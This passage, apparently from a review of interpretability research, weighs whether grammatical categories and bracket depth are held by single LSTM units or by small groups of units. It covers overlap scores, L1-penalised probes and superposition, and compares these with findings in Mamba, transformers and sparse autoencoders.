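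Merrill also tested how well the infinite-weight limit describes real networks, whose weights are finite. The test strings had a run of a's, then the same number of b's, then a c, so predicting the c requires a count. Merrill trained networks with two units on runs of 5 to 1,000 letters and tested them on runs of 2,000 to 2,200. All three kinds were at least 99.9 per cent accurate, including the simple network and the GRU, which shouldn't be able to count. Those two were evidently using a finer code that the limit rules out. Adding a little random noise to the memory at each step destroyed that code, and accuracy fell to 49.9 per cent for the simple network and 53.9 per cent for the GRU. The LSTM stayed at 99.9 per cent.

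Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained LSTMs on strings of balanced brackets and examined the individual units. The training strings had up to 50 brackets, and the harder test strings had 52 to 100. An LSTM with three units was perfect on the harder strings in nine runs out of ten and made one mistake in the tenth. A network with a single unit could also learn the task, and its cell state went up at "(" and down at ")".

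They then mixed six kinds of bracket in one string. Each kind had to balance, but different kinds could cross, as in "( [ ) ]". In a network with eight units, six acted as separate counters, each tracking the depth of one kind of bracket. This is a very clear case of one unit per category, but a very limited one, because the categories were only kinds of bracket.

Shibata and colleagues trained networks of at least 100 units on real sentence structures and still found such counters. The correlation between bracket depth and the best unit of the cell state was 0.9969 in the Paren network, 0.9978 in the Paren+W network, and 0.9995 in a network trained on Lisp, a programming language in which almost everything sits inside brackets. Okamoto and colleagues had earlier found 0.998 for Paren and 0.9986 for Paren+W, and several units in their Paren network had correlations extremely close to 1. Even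 at the lowest of these correlations, a straight line leaves only about 0.6 per cent of the unit's variation unexplained. When Shibata and colleagues plotted the unit's value over dozens of sentences, the lines formed a mesh with steps of about one.

The Paren unit departed from the straight line at depth 0, where it had two typical values, about −1 and about −2. Okamoto and colleagues think the first belongs to the marker that opens a sentence and the second to the point where all the brackets have closed. Depth is 0 in both situations, but the unit's value differs, so a later layer could recognise the end of a sentence from this unit alone.

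### Labelled brackets are harder to count

Tag and Tag+W have many kinds of bracket, and no unit follows the depth of one kind so exactly. For verb phrases, the best correlation Okamoto and colleagues found was 0.86 with tags alone and 0.92 with tags and words. The units' values rise with depth but scatter widely at each depth, and the researchers doubt that verb-phrase depth alone sets them. However, the best unit for noun-phrase depth in the Tag network of Shibata and colleagues had little scatter. For the remaining combinations of phrase and format, they accept that no single unit encodes only the depth of a particular label.

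This is a little surprising, since a unit would only have to add one at "(VP" and subtract one at "VP)" to count verb phrases. An experiment by Suzgun and colleagues suggests why training might not produce such a unit. They tested LSTMs on strings with two kinds of bracket that had to nest properly, so that "( [ ] )" was allowed but "( [ ) ]" wasn't. The best run got only 48 per cent of the short test strings right and 1.5 per cent of the long ones.

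Separate counters can't solve this task. After either "( [" or "[ (", one round and one square bracket are open, so the two counters have the same values. But the next closing bracket must be "]" in the first case and ")" in the second. Merrill's later *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) describes the same limit for LSTMs with fully saturated gates, which can count one kind of bracket without error but can't handle two kinds that nest.

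Treebank brackets have to nest properly too, and there are about 70 labels. A count of two open verb phrases and three open noun phrases doesn't determine which one closes next. In the Tag network, at least 90 per cent of the predictions were right for each common closing bracket, so the networks must have used more than plain counts. A unit that combined verb-phrase depth with some record of order would help predict the right bracket, and it would correlate less than perfectly with depth. This fits both the good predictions and the scattered values, but nobody has shown that the units work this way.

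### The lowest overlaps

A unit doesn't need to represent depth correctly to separate words inside a category from words outside it. The table gives the lowest overlap of any unit for verb phrases (VP) and common nouns (NN), in each team's stated format.

| Source | Category | Format | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okamoto and colleagues | VP | Tag | 0.28 |
| Okamoto and colleagues | VP | Tag+W | 0.12 |
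| Okamoto and colleagues | NN | Tag | 0.03 |
| Shibata and colleagues | VP | Tag+W | 0.28 |
| Shibata and colleagues | NN | Tag+W | 0.06 |
| Shibata and colleagues | NN | Paren+W according to the caption | 0.07 |

The noun figures agree fairly well, with balanced errors between 1.5 and 3.5 per cent. Okamoto and colleagues explain how the unit does it. Its value is always close to −1 just after the network reads "(NN", so the token seems to reset the unit. (Whether such a unit represents nouns, or just the bracket that announces them, is a separate question.)

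For verb phrases the two papers conflict. Okamoto and colleagues found 0.12 for tags with words, and Shibata and colleagues give 0.28 for what they call the same format. The difference is large, since it means a balanced error of 6 per cent or 14 per cent. Neither paper reconciles the figures. There are several differences between the two studies that could have produced different networks:

- Okamoto and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training text), and Shibata and colleagues for 20.
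- For the Tag network, Okamoto and colleagues don't mention choosing a particular epoch, as they do for the formats with words. Shibata and colleagues always kept the epoch with the best test accuracy.
- Okamoto and colleagues picked their test sentences at random, while Shibata and colleagues took evenly spaced ones.
- Okamoto and colleagues dropped the brackets around single words in Tag+W. Shibata and colleagues define the format only as labelled brackets and words.

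The last difference could matter most for nouns. If "(NN" comes before every common noun, a unit can reset on that token; otherwise, the network has to recognise the noun from the word itself.

But both papers may have used the same networks. Each includes an analysis that combines several units to detect verb phrases, and its results for Tag and Tag+W match to the last digit. Two separate training runs would hardly ever produce that. If the overlaps also came from the same networks, one of the two figures for Tag+W must be wrong. The later paper's figure for Tag+W, 0.28, is exactly what Okamoto and colleagues found for Tag, so the later paper may have attached the Tag figure to Tag+W. This is a guess, and only the original data could confirm it.

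The noun figure of 0.07 has a similar problem. Shibata and colleagues give 0.06 for nouns and then 0.07 in the next paragraph, where they discuss a histogram captioned as Paren+W. They say it shows the effect of the token "(NN". But brackets in Paren+W have no labels, so that token can't occur there, and either the caption or the explanation must be wrong.

The best evidence for verb phrases is therefore the overlap score of 0.12 that Okamoto and colleagues report, if it is right. On running text, that score implies an error rate between 3.6 and 8.4 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for always guessing "inside". One unit out of 1,000 would then be enough to remove at least 70 per cent of those errors, in a network trained only to predict the next token.

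Shibata and colleagues describe their own results more modestly, saying that a common noun is easy to recognise from a single unit and a verb phrase is slightly difficult. Okamoto and colleagues, looking at the histogram with an overlap of 0.28, thought that even the best unit could not achieve complete separation.

Neither paper gives an overlap score for a network trained on plain text. Okamoto and colleagues left such networks for later work, and Shibata and colleagues trained one but studied it by other means. For plain text, the evidence for the single-unit view has to come from the maps of Qian and colleagues and from findings about related properties, such as the singular and plural units in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*.

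### The best separator and the best depth tracker

The unit with the lowest overlap isn't necessarily the one that tracks nesting depth best, because the overlap score treats all depths above 0 alike, whether one level or three.

Two invented units show the difference. Suppose 30 per cent of words have a verb-phrase depth of 0, 30 per cent a depth of 1, 25 per cent a depth of 2 and 15 per cent a depth of 3. Unit A tracks the depth imperfectly. At each level, its value equals the depth for 60 per cent of the words, is one too low for 20 per cent and is one too high for 20 per cent. Unit B takes only two values, 0 at depth 0 and 1 at every other depth.

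| | Correlation with depth | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A, a noisy counter | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Unit B, a clean switch | 0.78 | 0.00 |

A researcher would choose unit A when looking for depth and unit B when looking for the category. Most of unit A's overlap comes from mistakes around the edge of the phrase, where a word outside it can have a value of 1 and a word at depth 1 can have a value of 0. Mistakes between depth 2 and depth 3 lower the correlation but don't change the overlap.

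This helps the single-unit view, because a moderate depth correlation is no evidence against a category unit. A network could have a perfect switch for verb phrases even if none of its units correlated with depth above 0.8. But a high depth correlation is only indirect evidence of a good category unit. The two papers' best depth units for verb phrases may have had worse overlaps than those in the table.

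### How a noun unit can have a low overlap and a weak correlation

The two measures disagree for common nouns. Shibata and colleagues found that the highest correlation of any unit with the noun label was 0.31, while the lowest overlap was 0.07. This may be surprising, because common nouns never nest, so counting and switching are equivalent for them.

The explanation is in what the unit does on all the other words. For a yes/no label, the correlation is

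$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{s}\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the unit's average values on nouns and on other words, $s$ is the standard deviation of its values on all words and $\pi$ is the share of nouns. The correlation is weak if the averages are close together compared with the overall spread. The overlap doesn't depend on the averages, so it can be low all the same.

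Suppose 10 per cent of words are nouns and the unit always resets to −1 on them. On other words it computes something else, and its values spread over several whole numbers.

| Cell-state value | Share of nouns | Share of other words | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

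In this invented example, the overlap is 0.06. The averages are −1 for nouns and 0.25 for other words, and the standard deviation over all words is about 1.27, which makes the correlation −0.30. These figures are close to the real ones and fit Okamoto and colleagues' remark that the value clusters around −1 after "(NN".

If the published 0.31 is the strongest correlation in either direction, no unit in the network is a clean switch for nouns, with one value on nouns and another on everything else. Such a unit would have a correlation close to 1 or −1. The unit with an overlap of 0.07 must vary a good deal on words that aren't nouns, so it is probably useful for something else as well. Picking out the nouns may also take more than one cut-off. In the invented case, two cut-offs around −1 give a balanced error of 3 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the best single cut-off.

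This is no objection to the claim that one unit is enough to tell nouns from other words, because an observer can still use the unit's value to do so. It is more of a problem for the stronger claim that the unit's function is to mark nouns.

### Newer recurrent models

LSTMs are no longer the usual choice for language models, but newer recurrent designs such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM also carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that scores single units of that memory against syntactic categories, although it covered RWKV less thoroughly than the others. Nobody seems to have repeated the overlap experiment on any of these newer designs.

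According to *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025), the main part of the state in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters has 1,536 × 16 numbers in each of 24 layers. That gives 589,824 candidates for a noun unit, compared with 1,000 in the largest LSTMs of Shibata and colleagues. The calculation would still take little compute, but there would be too many histograms for a researcher to look through by hand.

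The existing studies look at larger parts of the model than single units. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* examines what the complete hidden state loses and finds that it loses numerals at a significantly different rate from eleven other word classes, including nouns, verbs and determiners. This difference doesn't locate any class in a particular unit. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) also examines Mamba's recurrent state as a whole and finds that it keeps concepts from earlier in the text in a form that can be turned back into words.

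*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) offers more relevant evidence. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in Mamba responded to pieces of web addresses, timestamps and hyphens, while Pythia had separate features for them. Pythia is a transformer, the now standard design, which has access to all earlier tokens instead of compressing them into a fixed memory. The study suggests that Mamba may save space by merging minor formatting and syntactic distinctions. If so, units that cleanly separate fine categories would be harder to find in Mamba than in a transformer. However, the comparison rests on a single matched pair of features, and a sparse autoencoder feature is not a unit of the recurrent state.

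Transformers also have single neurons that favour certain word classes. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) examined neurons in one layer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Neuron 6984 was selective for determiners, much like unit 30 in the small LSTM of Qian and colleagues. Neuron 4457 separated prepositions and similar words from determiners, and neuron 4093 mainly distinguished past-tense verbs. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) found neurons in Llama-3-8B whose activity correlates with whether the next word is a verb, noun, adjective or adverb, although it confirmed this with a classifier that combined many such neurons.

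These neurons are in layers that compute their values anew at every token, so they are more comparable to an LSTM's gates than to its cell state. They can mark a determiner when one appears, but they can't store a value from the beginning of a verb phrase to its end.

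## The case that a category is spread over a small group of units

The best verb-phrase unit in the Tag network has an overlap of 0.28, so even an ideal observer using that unit alone would mislabel many words. A weighted sum of several units does much better. Okamoto and colleagues took this to mean that no single unit fully represents the verb phrase, and that a fairly small number of units more plausibly represent it together.

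### Logistic regression with an L1 penalty

Both LSTM teams measured the size of the group with logistic regression. The regression is a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers train on the network's internal values while the network itself stays as it is. It gives every unit a weight, adds up the weighted values and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{inside}) = \sigma(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n + b)$$

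An ordinary fit would give almost every unit some weight, which says little about how many units the classifier needs. The researchers therefore added an L1 penalty, a charge on the total size of the weights. The fit then minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{correct label of word } t) \;+\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_i |w_i|$$

A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. Penalizing the absolute values of the weights sets some of them to exactly zero. The first small step away from zero adds as much to the penalty as any later step of the same size, so a unit keeps a weight only if that first step improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. If the penalty were on the squares of the weights, the first step would add almost nothing to it, and nearly every unit would keep a small weight.

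A group with as many units as there are non-zero weights is enough to reach a given accuracy with one weighted sum and one cut-off. A smaller group might do as well, and the units with zero weight may still be informative. If two units are near copies of each other, as with the several units in the Paren network that followed bracket depth almost perfectly, the fit can keep one and drop the other. The fit also tends to favour units with a wider range, because a unit whose values run from −5 to 5 needs only a tenth of the weight of one that runs from −0.5 to 0.5 to have the same effect. Neither paper mentions rescaling the units first.

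### How many units it takes to find a verb phrase

Both papers give the same results for verb phrases. A classifier that always answers "inside" is right about 70 per cent of the time.

| C | Tag: units used (of 200) | Tag: accuracy | Tag+W: units used (of 1,000) | Tag+W: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 82 | 0.996 | 134 | 0.9996 |
| 0.001 | 56 | 0.994 | 100 | 0.9992 |
| 0.0003 | 34 | 0.991 | 71 | 0.998 |
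| 0.0001 | 21 | 0.98 | 51 | 0.991 |
| 0.00003 | 8 | 0.96 | 27 | 0.97 |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 0.91 | 12 | 0.87 |

These numbers support a group only if no single unit can match them. Neither paper gives the accuracy of the best single unit, but the overlap sets limits on it. With 0.7 of the words inside and 0.3 outside, the error lies between 0.3 and 0.7 times the overlap, so an overlap of 0.28 means an accuracy between about 0.80 and 0.92. The exact figure depends on which class the errors fall in. If every inside word has a high value and so do 28 per cent of the outside words, the guesser gets only those outside words wrong, which are 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084 of the text. If instead every outside word has a low value and so do 28 per cent of the inside words, the guesser gets only those inside words wrong, which are 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.196 of the text.

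The upper limit applies to the whole Tag network, because 0.28 is the lowest overlap of any unit in it. Every other unit has at least as much overlap and therefore an error of at least 0.084. So five units with an accuracy of 0.91 prove nothing, since a single unit might do as well. But eight units reach 0.96, which no single unit can. With 34 units there are about 9 errors in 1,000 words, compared with at least 84 for any one unit. (If the published 0.28 is the common area divided by the covered area, even the group of five is better than any single unit.)

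For Tag+W, the comparison depends on which of the two published overlaps is right. An overlap of 0.28 again limits every single unit to an accuracy of 0.92, well below the 0.97 that 27 units achieve. An overlap of 0.12 puts the best unit between 0.916 and 0.964. At the top of that range, the group of 27 is barely ahead of the best unit, but the group of 51 still makes only about a quarter as many errors as that unit.

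The 12-unit classifier in the last row of the table has an accuracy of only 0.87, which is odd if a single unit with an overlap of 0.12 can reach at least 0.916. The penalty may explain this. It shrinks the weights it doesn't remove, and when they are all small, the predicted probability stays close to the overall share of 0.7 for every word, so the classifier labels too many words "inside". Refitting the same 12 units without the penalty would probably raise their accuracy, but neither paper reports this. Alternatively, the best unit may need several cut-offs, which a weighted sum can't supply, or the figure of 0.12 may be wrong.

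For common nouns, the best single unit already does so well that a group of units can do only slightly better. The argument for groups is mainly about phrases.

### How a sum can follow depth when no unit does

A group of units also predicts nesting depth better than a single unit does. Okamoto and colleagues fitted verb-phrase depth with ordinary linear regression and with lasso, which adds an L1 penalty. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true depth.

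| Predictor | Tag | Tag+W |
|---|---|---|
| Best single unit | 0.865 | 0.92 |
| Lasso | 0.977, with 13 units | 0.991, with 33 units |
| Ordinary regression, all units | 0.990 | 0.997 |

The best single unit in the Tag network explains about 75 per cent of the variation in depth, while 13 units together explain more than 95 per cent. Shibata and colleagues report correlations of 0.983 for Tag and 0.995 for Tag+W, which fall between the lasso and ordinary figures in the earlier paper. They also report 0.940 for the nesting of one construct, `lambda`, in Lisp programs. To check the predictions, Okamoto and colleagues labelled a word "inside" if the depth predicted from the Tag network was 0.5 or more. These labels were right for 99.3 per cent of words without the lasso penalty and 96.3 per cent with it.

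A sum can do this because one unit can cancel the part of another that has nothing to do with verb phrases. Suppose that unit A adds up verb-phrase depth and the noun-phrase label, and that unit B has only the noun-phrase label. For the shortened Vinken sentence, their values are:

| Word | VP depth | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vinken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
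| will | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| join | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| the | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| board | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the verb-phrase label, unit A has an overlap of 0.25 and unit B an overlap of 0.83, so a ranking by overlap would put B among the least useful units. But A minus B equals the depth exactly and has no overlap. The overlap score is computed for each unit separately, so it misses units that are useful because they correct another unit.

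For the network trained on plain text, the regression still gives a positive relationship with verb-phrase depth, but Shibata and colleagues describe it as weaker and less accurate than with brackets in the text. Some of this loss may come from the task itself, since it's impossible to tell from "join the board" alone whether the verb phrase has ended. The figures of 0.99 apply to networks trained on text with brackets marking where every phrase begins and ends, so they don't show that a small group of units is enough in an ordinary language model.

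### Nouns and verbs in networks trained on plain text

For plain text, Shibata and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The method doesn't use grammatical labels, so any grammar that appears in the leading components is not the result of training a classifier to find it.

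Frequent words distort the result because the analysis counts every occurrence of a word. The researchers therefore ran the analysis on all occurrences, averaged the resulting vectors for each distinct word, and ran it again on the averages. For the update vectors $u$, the leading component now separated nouns from verbs. Other components separated singular from plural nouns, and base forms of verbs from forms such as "joins".

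The update vectors showed grammatical roles more clearly than the cell state did. The words whose average cell state was most similar to that of "her" were "his", then "mother", "playing", "mind" and "husband". With update vectors, the most similar words were mostly other possessives. This is probably because the cell state carries information about the surrounding text as well as the current word, while the update depends more on what the current word adds.

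Averaging gives a word that can be a noun or a verb, such as "plan", a single position, so the analysis sorts vocabulary words more than their individual uses in sentences. The researchers did examine separate occurrences of "that", which can be used like "if", "this" or "which". These uses formed clusters on a two-dimensional map of the update vectors, but the clusters were not completely separate.

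The component analysis is good evidence that the difference between nouns and verbs is one of the main ways the updates vary. It is weaker evidence that this difference is spread over only a small group of units. A component is a single direction, but it is a weighted sum of all 1,000 units, and many of the weights may be substantial. Shibata and colleagues describe syntax as occupying a low-dimensional subspace, but a subspace with few directions can still involve many units.

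*LSTMVis* is mainly about a tool for exploring hidden units, but it also has evidence about phrases in plain text, from a network with two layers and 650 units, trained on the Penn Treebank. A user selects a stretch of text and a threshold, and the tool lists the units that stay above the threshold for the whole stretch. It then searches the corpus for other stretches where the same units are on. Selecting the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, most of them with different words. Selecting a stretch that began with "has invited" returned unfinished verb phrases.

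To check this outside the tool, the researchers recorded which units stayed on throughout each multi-word phrase in part of the treebank, and applied principal component analysis to these on/off patterns. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups. The researchers showed this in a plot but gave no error rate, and phrase length might account for some of the separation, because fewer units are likely to stay on through a longer phrase. They also looked for single units with a clear meaning. They rarely found any in text, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas, but in a network trained on the chords of pop songs, single units followed whole chord progressions.

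### One unit against the full layer

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, directly compared one unit with a full layer, but for word boundaries rather than phrases. They trained LSTMs and plain recurrent networks on Wikipedia text in English, German and Italian, one letter at a time, with all the spaces removed. Information about where words end helps predict the next letter, and they looked for units that encoded this information.

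For each network, they took the unit that correlated best with the ends of words. In the LSTMs, this correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. They then trained one classifier that applied a single cut-off to that unit's activation and another that used the whole hidden layer. On running text, they scored both by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the real boundaries and few false ones. In a stricter test, half of the positions were boundaries, and the test words did not occur in the training data. They scored this test by accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%.

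| Network | One unit, F1 | Full layer, F1 | One unit, strict test | Full layer, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English LSTM | 87.7 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| German LSTM | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Italian LSTM | 85.6 | 92.2 | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| English plain network | 65.6 | 90.5 | 65.9 | 76.8 |
| German plain network | 70.4 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 75.8 |
| Italian plain network | 71.3 | 91.5 | 71.4 | 75.9 |

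In running text, one LSTM unit comes within 5 to 7 points of the full layer, which favors the single-unit view. But in the strict test for English, the single unit is wrong more than twice as often as the full layer. German is the exception, with the single unit slightly ahead. The full layer includes that unit, so it has at least as much information, but its classifier had to fit more than 1,000 weights from 1,000 examples and probably learned some chance patterns in its training sample. If so, the other full-layer scores are also lower than they could be.

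The plain recurrent networks lose much more when the classifier uses only one unit, 24.9 points for English compared with 5.3 for the LSTM. The two kinds of network therefore seem to spread similar information over their units differently. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the plain networks had twice as many units and were worse at predicting letters. Hahn and Baroni tested one unit and the full layer but nothing in between, so their results don't show whether ten units would have matched the full layer.

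### Searching for the most informative group

The regressions with an L1 penalty select a group indirectly, by removing weights. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) search for a group directly and judge it by how well it predicts the label on held-out words. They suspected that choosing units by the size of their weights would be unreliable, because the weights depend on how much each unit varies, how strongly units correlate and how strong the penalty is.

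There are usually too many possible groups of units to test them all. A vector of 768 units contains more than 290,000 pairs, and far more groups of larger sizes. A greedy search avoids this by finding the best single unit, then the unit that helps most when added to it, and so on. Even so, selecting 50 units would require about 38,000 classifiers if a new one were trained for each candidate. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore needed a probe that they could train once and then use for any group.

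The probe models each value of a grammatical property, such as past or present tense, with a multivariate bell curve. Each curve has a mean for every unit and a covariance for every pair of units. Deleting the entries for all the other units gives the curve for a smaller group, with no further training. The probability of "past" comes from comparing the heights of the two curves at the observed values. Unlike a logistic regression, this probe can have a curved boundary, so it can also use a unit whose values are near zero for one class and far from zero in both directions for the other.

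The researchers applied the method to 36 languages and to properties such as tense, number, gender and case. They used word vectors from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and from BERT, a transformer whose vectors depend on the sentence. About 10 units captured most of the available information in fastText, compared with about 35 of 768 in BERT. Two units separated past from present tense fairly well in BERT's English vectors, but adding more still helped. The researchers described the information as "focal" in fastText and more dispersed in BERT.

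The BERT figure is about 5 per cent of the vector, the same share as the 51 of 1,000 units in the Tag+W network. This may be a coincidence, since the properties, the networks and the standards for how many units are "enough" all differ. In both cases, though, a small group of units, rather than a single one, carries most of the information about the property.

The method fits bell curves to the data, so it can't be applied to an LSTM's cell state without changes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues accept that their vectors probably don't follow bell curves, and a cell-state unit with separate peaks at 0, 1 and 2 certainly doesn't. A poor fit makes the probe underestimate the information in a group of units. In some cases their estimate fell when they added a unit, although an extra unit can't reduce the true information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports the same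 problem and treats it as confirmation that bell curves describe some units badly. A greedy search can also miss pairs such as A and B in the Vinken example, because B looks nearly useless until A is in the group.

### Is a single unit a natural thing to read?

All of these counts assume that units are sensible things to count, which they wouldn't be in a network made only of matrix multiplications. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates this with three-number vectors. Suppose a network represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). One can change the matrices so that these concepts become (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), and the network's output stays the same even though the individual numbers no longer have meanings.

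The forget gate rules this out for an LSTM's cell state, as a small example shows. Suppose unit A holds 3 and unit B holds 2, and the gate keeps A and erases B, leaving 3 and 0. Now imagine a network that stores the sum and the difference instead. It starts with 5 and 1 and should end with 3 and 3. Its gate would have to multiply the sum by 0.6 and the difference by 3, but a gate value can't be greater than 1. In general, for a rotation $R$ of the cell state, the forget step becomes

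$$c'_t = R\,\mathrm{diag}(f_t)\,R^{\top} c'_{t-1} + R\,u_t$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(f_t)$ is the matrix with the forget values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the forget values of different units can vary freely, the matrix $R\,\mathrm{diag}(f_t)\,R^{\top}$ acts unit by unit only when the rotation does no more than reorder the units or flip their signs. Any other rotation would break the computation.

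The argument is a little weaker for trained networks than for LSTMs in general. Most forget values are close to 1, and rotating units with the same forget value among themselves doesn't affect the forget step. But the functions that produce the updates and the output also act on each unit separately, so a rotation would still change their results.

Although the axes of the cell state are special, each axis need not have one grammatical meaning. The gates receive their inputs through full matrices, so in the largest networks of Shibata and colleagues, each gate value depends on a weighted sum of all 3,001 numbers in the input vector $x_t$. The gate then applies $\sigma$ to this sum, as logistic regression does. If a regression can recognise a verb phrase from 51 cell-state units, a gate can use the same weighted sum without any special mechanism. Gathering a category into a single unit would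 therefore bring the network little benefit.

A low count of non-zero weights doesn't prove that the original axes matter, either. If the cell states varied along only 50 directions, almost any 50 units would be enough to reconstruct the whole vector, even after a random rotation had mixed the units together. One could test this by randomly rotating the saved cell states and repeating the regression. If the classifier still needed about 50 units, the low count would reflect the small number of directions, but if it needed several hundred, the information would be more concentrated in the original units than in random directions. Neither LSTM paper reports this test.

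### Superposition

A network can also benefit from using one unit for several features, because it can then store more features than it has units. This is called superposition, and it works when the features are rarely present together. Here is an invented example with three features and two units.

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

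To test for B, a later layer can multiply unit 1 by −0.5 and unit 2 by 0.87 and add the results. The total is 1 when only B is present and −0.5 when A or C is present alone, so a cut-off of 0.75 works. The same method works for A and C with other weights. If A and B are both present, however, the tests for A and B each give only 0.5, which is below the cut-off.

Unit 2 has an overlap of 0 for feature B, because no other feature gives it a value of 0.87. It also has an overlap of 0 for feature C. A researcher who tested only one of these features would report that unit 2 is perfectly selective for it. The common-noun unit with an overlap of 0.07 may be a real example of this.

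Superposition is a less likely explanation for verb phrases. About 70 per cent of words are inside one, so a verb-phrase feature would usually be present alongside other features and interfere with them. The verb-phrase signal is more plausibly spread out because several units each track something related, such as clause depth or the type of the last bracket, and their sum happens to give the label.

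### Sparse autoencoders and grammatical features

Researchers who study today's transformers often treat superposition as the normal case and use sparse autoencoders to undo it. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the model's original vector from a long list of features. Only a few features may be active at a time, because otherwise the autoencoder could copy each unit into its own feature.

One way to impose this is an L1 penalty, now applied to the feature values instead of the weights of a classifier. It has a similar side effect, in that shrinking the features can lower the loss even when it makes the reconstruction less accurate (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025). Another way is to keep only the highest feature values and set the rest to zero. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this, with 32 times as many features as units.

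Each feature corresponds to a direction in the original vector that usually involves many units. Solinsky and Pakhomov found features in Pythia-70m, a small transformer, for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for the need to produce a plural verb. Removing the relevant features from a plural subject made the model choose a singular verb. Two larger models gave similar results. Features for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the model represents the singular as the absence of the plural. On this evidence, a grammatical property can have a compact representation even if no single unit is dedicated to it.

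Word classes are less compact, even among features. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) asked whether Llama-3-8B has one feature per part of speech. They used an autoencoder with 131,072 features and a treebank of about 250,000 words. For each of 17 tags, they trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, as the LSTM teams had done with units instead of features. They then ranked the features by weight and counted how many of the top features they needed for 95 per cent of the words with that tag to activate at least one.

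The classifiers recognised most tags well, and a control with random labels indicated that they were not just memorising individual words. Each tag matched a compact group of features rather than a single one. The groups varied a lot in size, and related tags shared features. Autoencoders are designed to give separate concepts separate features, so this result is notable support for the group view. However, "noun" may be a linguist's summary of several finer distinctions that the model keeps apart, in which case one would expect a group of features.

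An autoencoder's features are useful but not neutral evidence of what a model contains, and it is uncertain how far they belong to the model itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that explanations built on such features may reflect the chosen method as well as the model's mechanism. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compared features with known concepts, each a pairing of a word and its position in the sentence, such as "actor" as the subject. It scored a feature by how often its value was higher on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. Ordinary autoencoders scored lower than versions given the correct concepts during training, as one would expect.

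### Neurons as a sparse alternative

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with beginnings of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They wanted the smallest set of neurons that would preserve this preference when every neuron outside the set had its average value. About 200 were enough for a nearly perfect result, roughly as few as with autoencoder features. (They counted a neuron separately at each word position, so the number of different neurons may be lower.)

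The number of units found depended heavily on where in the network the researchers looked. In each layer of a transformer, one block expands the vector with a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and mixes the results with a second matrix. Earlier work had usually examined the numbers after the second matrix. Arora and colleagues examined the numbers just before it and found sets of units about 100 times smaller. Their explanation is that the nonlinear function makes the axes at that point special, and the second matrix then mixes them. An LSTM's cell state should also have special axes because of its forget gate.

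The size of the set also depended on how the researchers ranked the neurons. With an older method, the sets of neurons had to be somewhat larger than the sets of autoencoder features, but a newer method removed this difference. A count of units therefore depends partly on the search method, as it does with the L1 penalty.

This work supports both views of the LSTM results. It supports reading individual units, since they are a reasonable basis for describing what the model does. But the basic result for agreement is a set of about 200 units, and the researchers say such sets are still too large for a person to interpret easily. In a different task, about state capitals, they did find one unit that had a strong effect by itself. Turning it down or up could change the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of their examples.

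The amount of mixing may determine how often such neurons occur. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes transformers trained so that most weights were zero and each neuron had only a few connections. The paper reports that the parts of the model responsible for simple tasks then often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, although the models became less capable as the weights became sparser. An LSTM with full weight matrices has no such restriction, so a category would probably come to need only one of its units by chance, and a small group is more likely.

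## The case that a unit's role must be tested by changing it

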